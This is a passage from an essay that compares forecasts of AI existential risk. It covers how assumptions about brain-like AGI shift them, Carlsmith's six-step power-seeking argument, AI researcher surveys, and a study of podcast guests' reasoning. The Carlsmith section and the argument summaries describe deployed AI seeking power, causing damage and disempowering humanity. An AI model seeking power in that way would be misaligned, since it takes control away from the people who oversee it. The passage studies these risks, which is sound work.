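| Chance that a brain-like AGI comes first | 20% | 10% | 70% | 12% |
| Chance that another design comes first | 0% | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| Total risk | 2% | 10% | 7% | 13.2% |

B's total for 2060, for example, is 0.6 × 15% + 0.1 × 10%, or 10%. B gives brain-like AGI a lower chance than A does because another design may arrive first, not necessarily because B thinks brain-like AGI is harder to build.

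B's risk is five times A's by 2060 but less than twice A's by 2150, although the gap shrinks only from 8 to 6.2 percentage points. Most of the difference in 2060 comes from timing. B's probability that AGI will have arrived is 3.5 times A's for 2060 but only 1.3 times A's for 2150, while B's average conditional risk is about 1.4 times A's at both dates. The assumption that AGI must be brain-like therefore matters most for estimates for nearer dates. The sceptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment also gave closer estimates for a longer period.

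The ratio falls only because A expects brain-like AGI to arrive eventually. If A thought the brain might be too hard to understand and gave brain-like AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2150, A's risk estimate would be 2.5%, and B's would still be more than five times as high.

Few people should be as certain as A. Someone who is 80% confident that A is right and 20% confident that B is right should put the risk by 2060 at 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. That is nearly double A's figure, and more than half of it comes from the 20% chance that B is right.

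### When the design matters more than the date

Bostrom and Jilk disagree about how dangerous a brain-like AGI would be. Keeping the forecasters' dates and changing only that conditional risk gives:

| Conditional risk of brain-like AGI | A, by 2060 | B, by 2060 | A, by 2150 | B, by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 1.4% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 7% | 13.2% |
| 40% | 8% | 13% | 28% | 16.8% |

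If the conditional risk of brain-like AGI is 40%, A now sees more risk by 2150 than B does, despite still expecting AGI later. This holds whenever that conditional risk is above about 21%. For A to see more risk than B by 2060, it would have to be above 90%, because A thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by then. So the expected arrival date matters more to short-run estimates, but the design can matter more over the long run.

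At a risk estimate of 2%, A has little to worry about at either date. But to reach that estimate, A has to believe both that AGI must be brain-like and that brain-like AGI would be much safer than other designs.

The conditional risk could also change over time. If preparation halved it for any AGI that arrives after 2060, then with the original numbers A's risk by 2150 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 5%, or 4.5% instead of 7%. If cheaper computing and more developers doubled it instead, A's risk would be 12%. Such changes affect A's estimate the most, because most of A's probability of AGI falls after 2060.

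### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided his estimate into six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
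| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

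Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. The first roughly corresponds to f, added up to 2070, and the product of the other five, about 8%, corresponds to r. A forecaster who thought such systems would have to wait for a theory of the brain might lower the first probability to 20%, which would reduce the total to 1.6% even if they accepted the other five. Someone who thought human-like systems would be easier to align might instead lower the third from 40% to 10%, which would reduce the total to about 1.3%.

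In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Expecting the technology sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even if it were certain to arrive by 2070, his other five probabilities would give only 8%. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps.

Carlsmith's definition doesn't mention design. An LLM agent or a brain-like AGI would count if it had the right abilities, and so would a system too narrow to be AGI but excellent at, say, military strategy and persuasion. So a person who is sure that full AGI must copy the brain could still expect these systems to arrive early.

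Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. He says his main arguments don't depend on any particular date, although the date can affect how much we learn about future risks from today's systems.

### What the surveys ask

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that nearly all the questions have stayed the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. One was about the overall value of the future, and the other was one of three more direct questions:

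| Question | States a date? | Assumes human-level AI arrives? | Mentions design? | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction? | No | Yes | No | 5% |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | No | No | No | 5% |
| How likely is an inability to control AI to cause it? | No | No | No | 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause it within 100 years? | Yes | No | No | 5% |

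Only the first question asks for something like r. The other three combine the chance that advanced AI arrives with the danger if it does, so a reader who disagrees with the respondents about design can't tell how much of the answer to change. Carlsmith's estimate is more useful here because he estimates the parts separately.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. The median was 10% for extinction through losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way, which includes loss of control and so can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, but hundreds answered each, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The wording therefore seems to have changed the answers about as much as the design assumption changes the two forecasters' estimates for 2150.

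Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%. This makes sense if respondents expected most of the danger within a century, and they did give a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But the 50% date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation was 2116. The two achievements are similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents' dates aren't reliable enough to support fine distinctions.

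Respondents also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. AI Impacts reports that between a third and a half of them gave 10% or more, depending on the question. The surveys ask about severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so their figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction alone. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that people on both sides use terms such as "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Carlsmith's estimate includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which that definition would exclude.

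In 2026 AI Impacts published another survey, which it had run in 2024. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no probability of extinction. It lists the series' questions as when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be, and doesn't include how such an AI would work among them.

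### Why people say they disagree

If estimates rarely mention design, perhaps people bring it up when they explain their views. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, examined the reasons that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, gave for their opinions about AI. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Their method has three main steps:

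1. Two LLMs separately summarise what a guest said about AI's risks and effects, then break it into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third LLM compares the results and settles on a final version.
2. The LLMs label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also add unstated premises that the argument needs.
3. The LLMs pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and look for the first point where the reasoning splits.

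For example, Yann LeCun told Fridman that engineers had made jet engines safe through decades of gradual improvement. The LLMs added the unstated premise that AI safety will develop in a similar way, which a pessimist could dispute while agreeing about the engines.

The revised study covers 7,477 pairs of arguments about existential risk. Forecasts were the root of disagreement 15 percentage points more often than their share of all premises would predict, and claims about causes 11.5 points more often. Current facts were the root about 20 points less often than expected, and value judgements about 5 points less often. In the formula, forecasts of when AGI will arrive affect f, and beliefs about what would make it seek power affect r.

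In the first version, definitions were also an unusually common root of disagreement, at 17% compared with an expected 4%. That result disappeared when Truong and colleagues added episodes and used newer models, so the finer details deserve some caution. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the revised chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But podcast guests aren't a random sample of people with opinions about AI, and 88% of these guests were men.

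Truong and colleagues think the main dispute about existential risk is over "design" and "emergence". Optimists tend to think engineers can design AI to behave as they intend, while pessimists expect it to develop behaviour that nobody planned. "Design" here means how much control engineers have, which has little to do with whether the AI resembles a person.

The study also lists the arguments that guests made about existential risk. Five of the 115 pessimistic chains of reasoning, from four speakers, are classed as "Alien AI minds evade human understanding", meaning that an AI's thinking or goals might be so unfamiliar that people fail to predict it or even recognise it as a mind. In six of the 101 optimistic chains, from five speakers, the reasoning is that AI won't threaten people because it lacks the drives that evolution gave us. Both arguments assume that machines will be unlike people,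 but together they make up only about 5% of all the chains.

This count probably understates how much the assumption matters. The most common pessimistic argument (14 chains from 12 speakers) is that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, partly because most possible goals leave no place for people. Someone who expected AGI to inherit human goals would reject that premise, even though human-like design isn't part of the argument. Similarly, ten optimistic chains include the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which may need breakthroughs beyond current deep learning. A guest could believe this because they think AGI must work like a brain, or because they expect today's methods to fail for some other reason.
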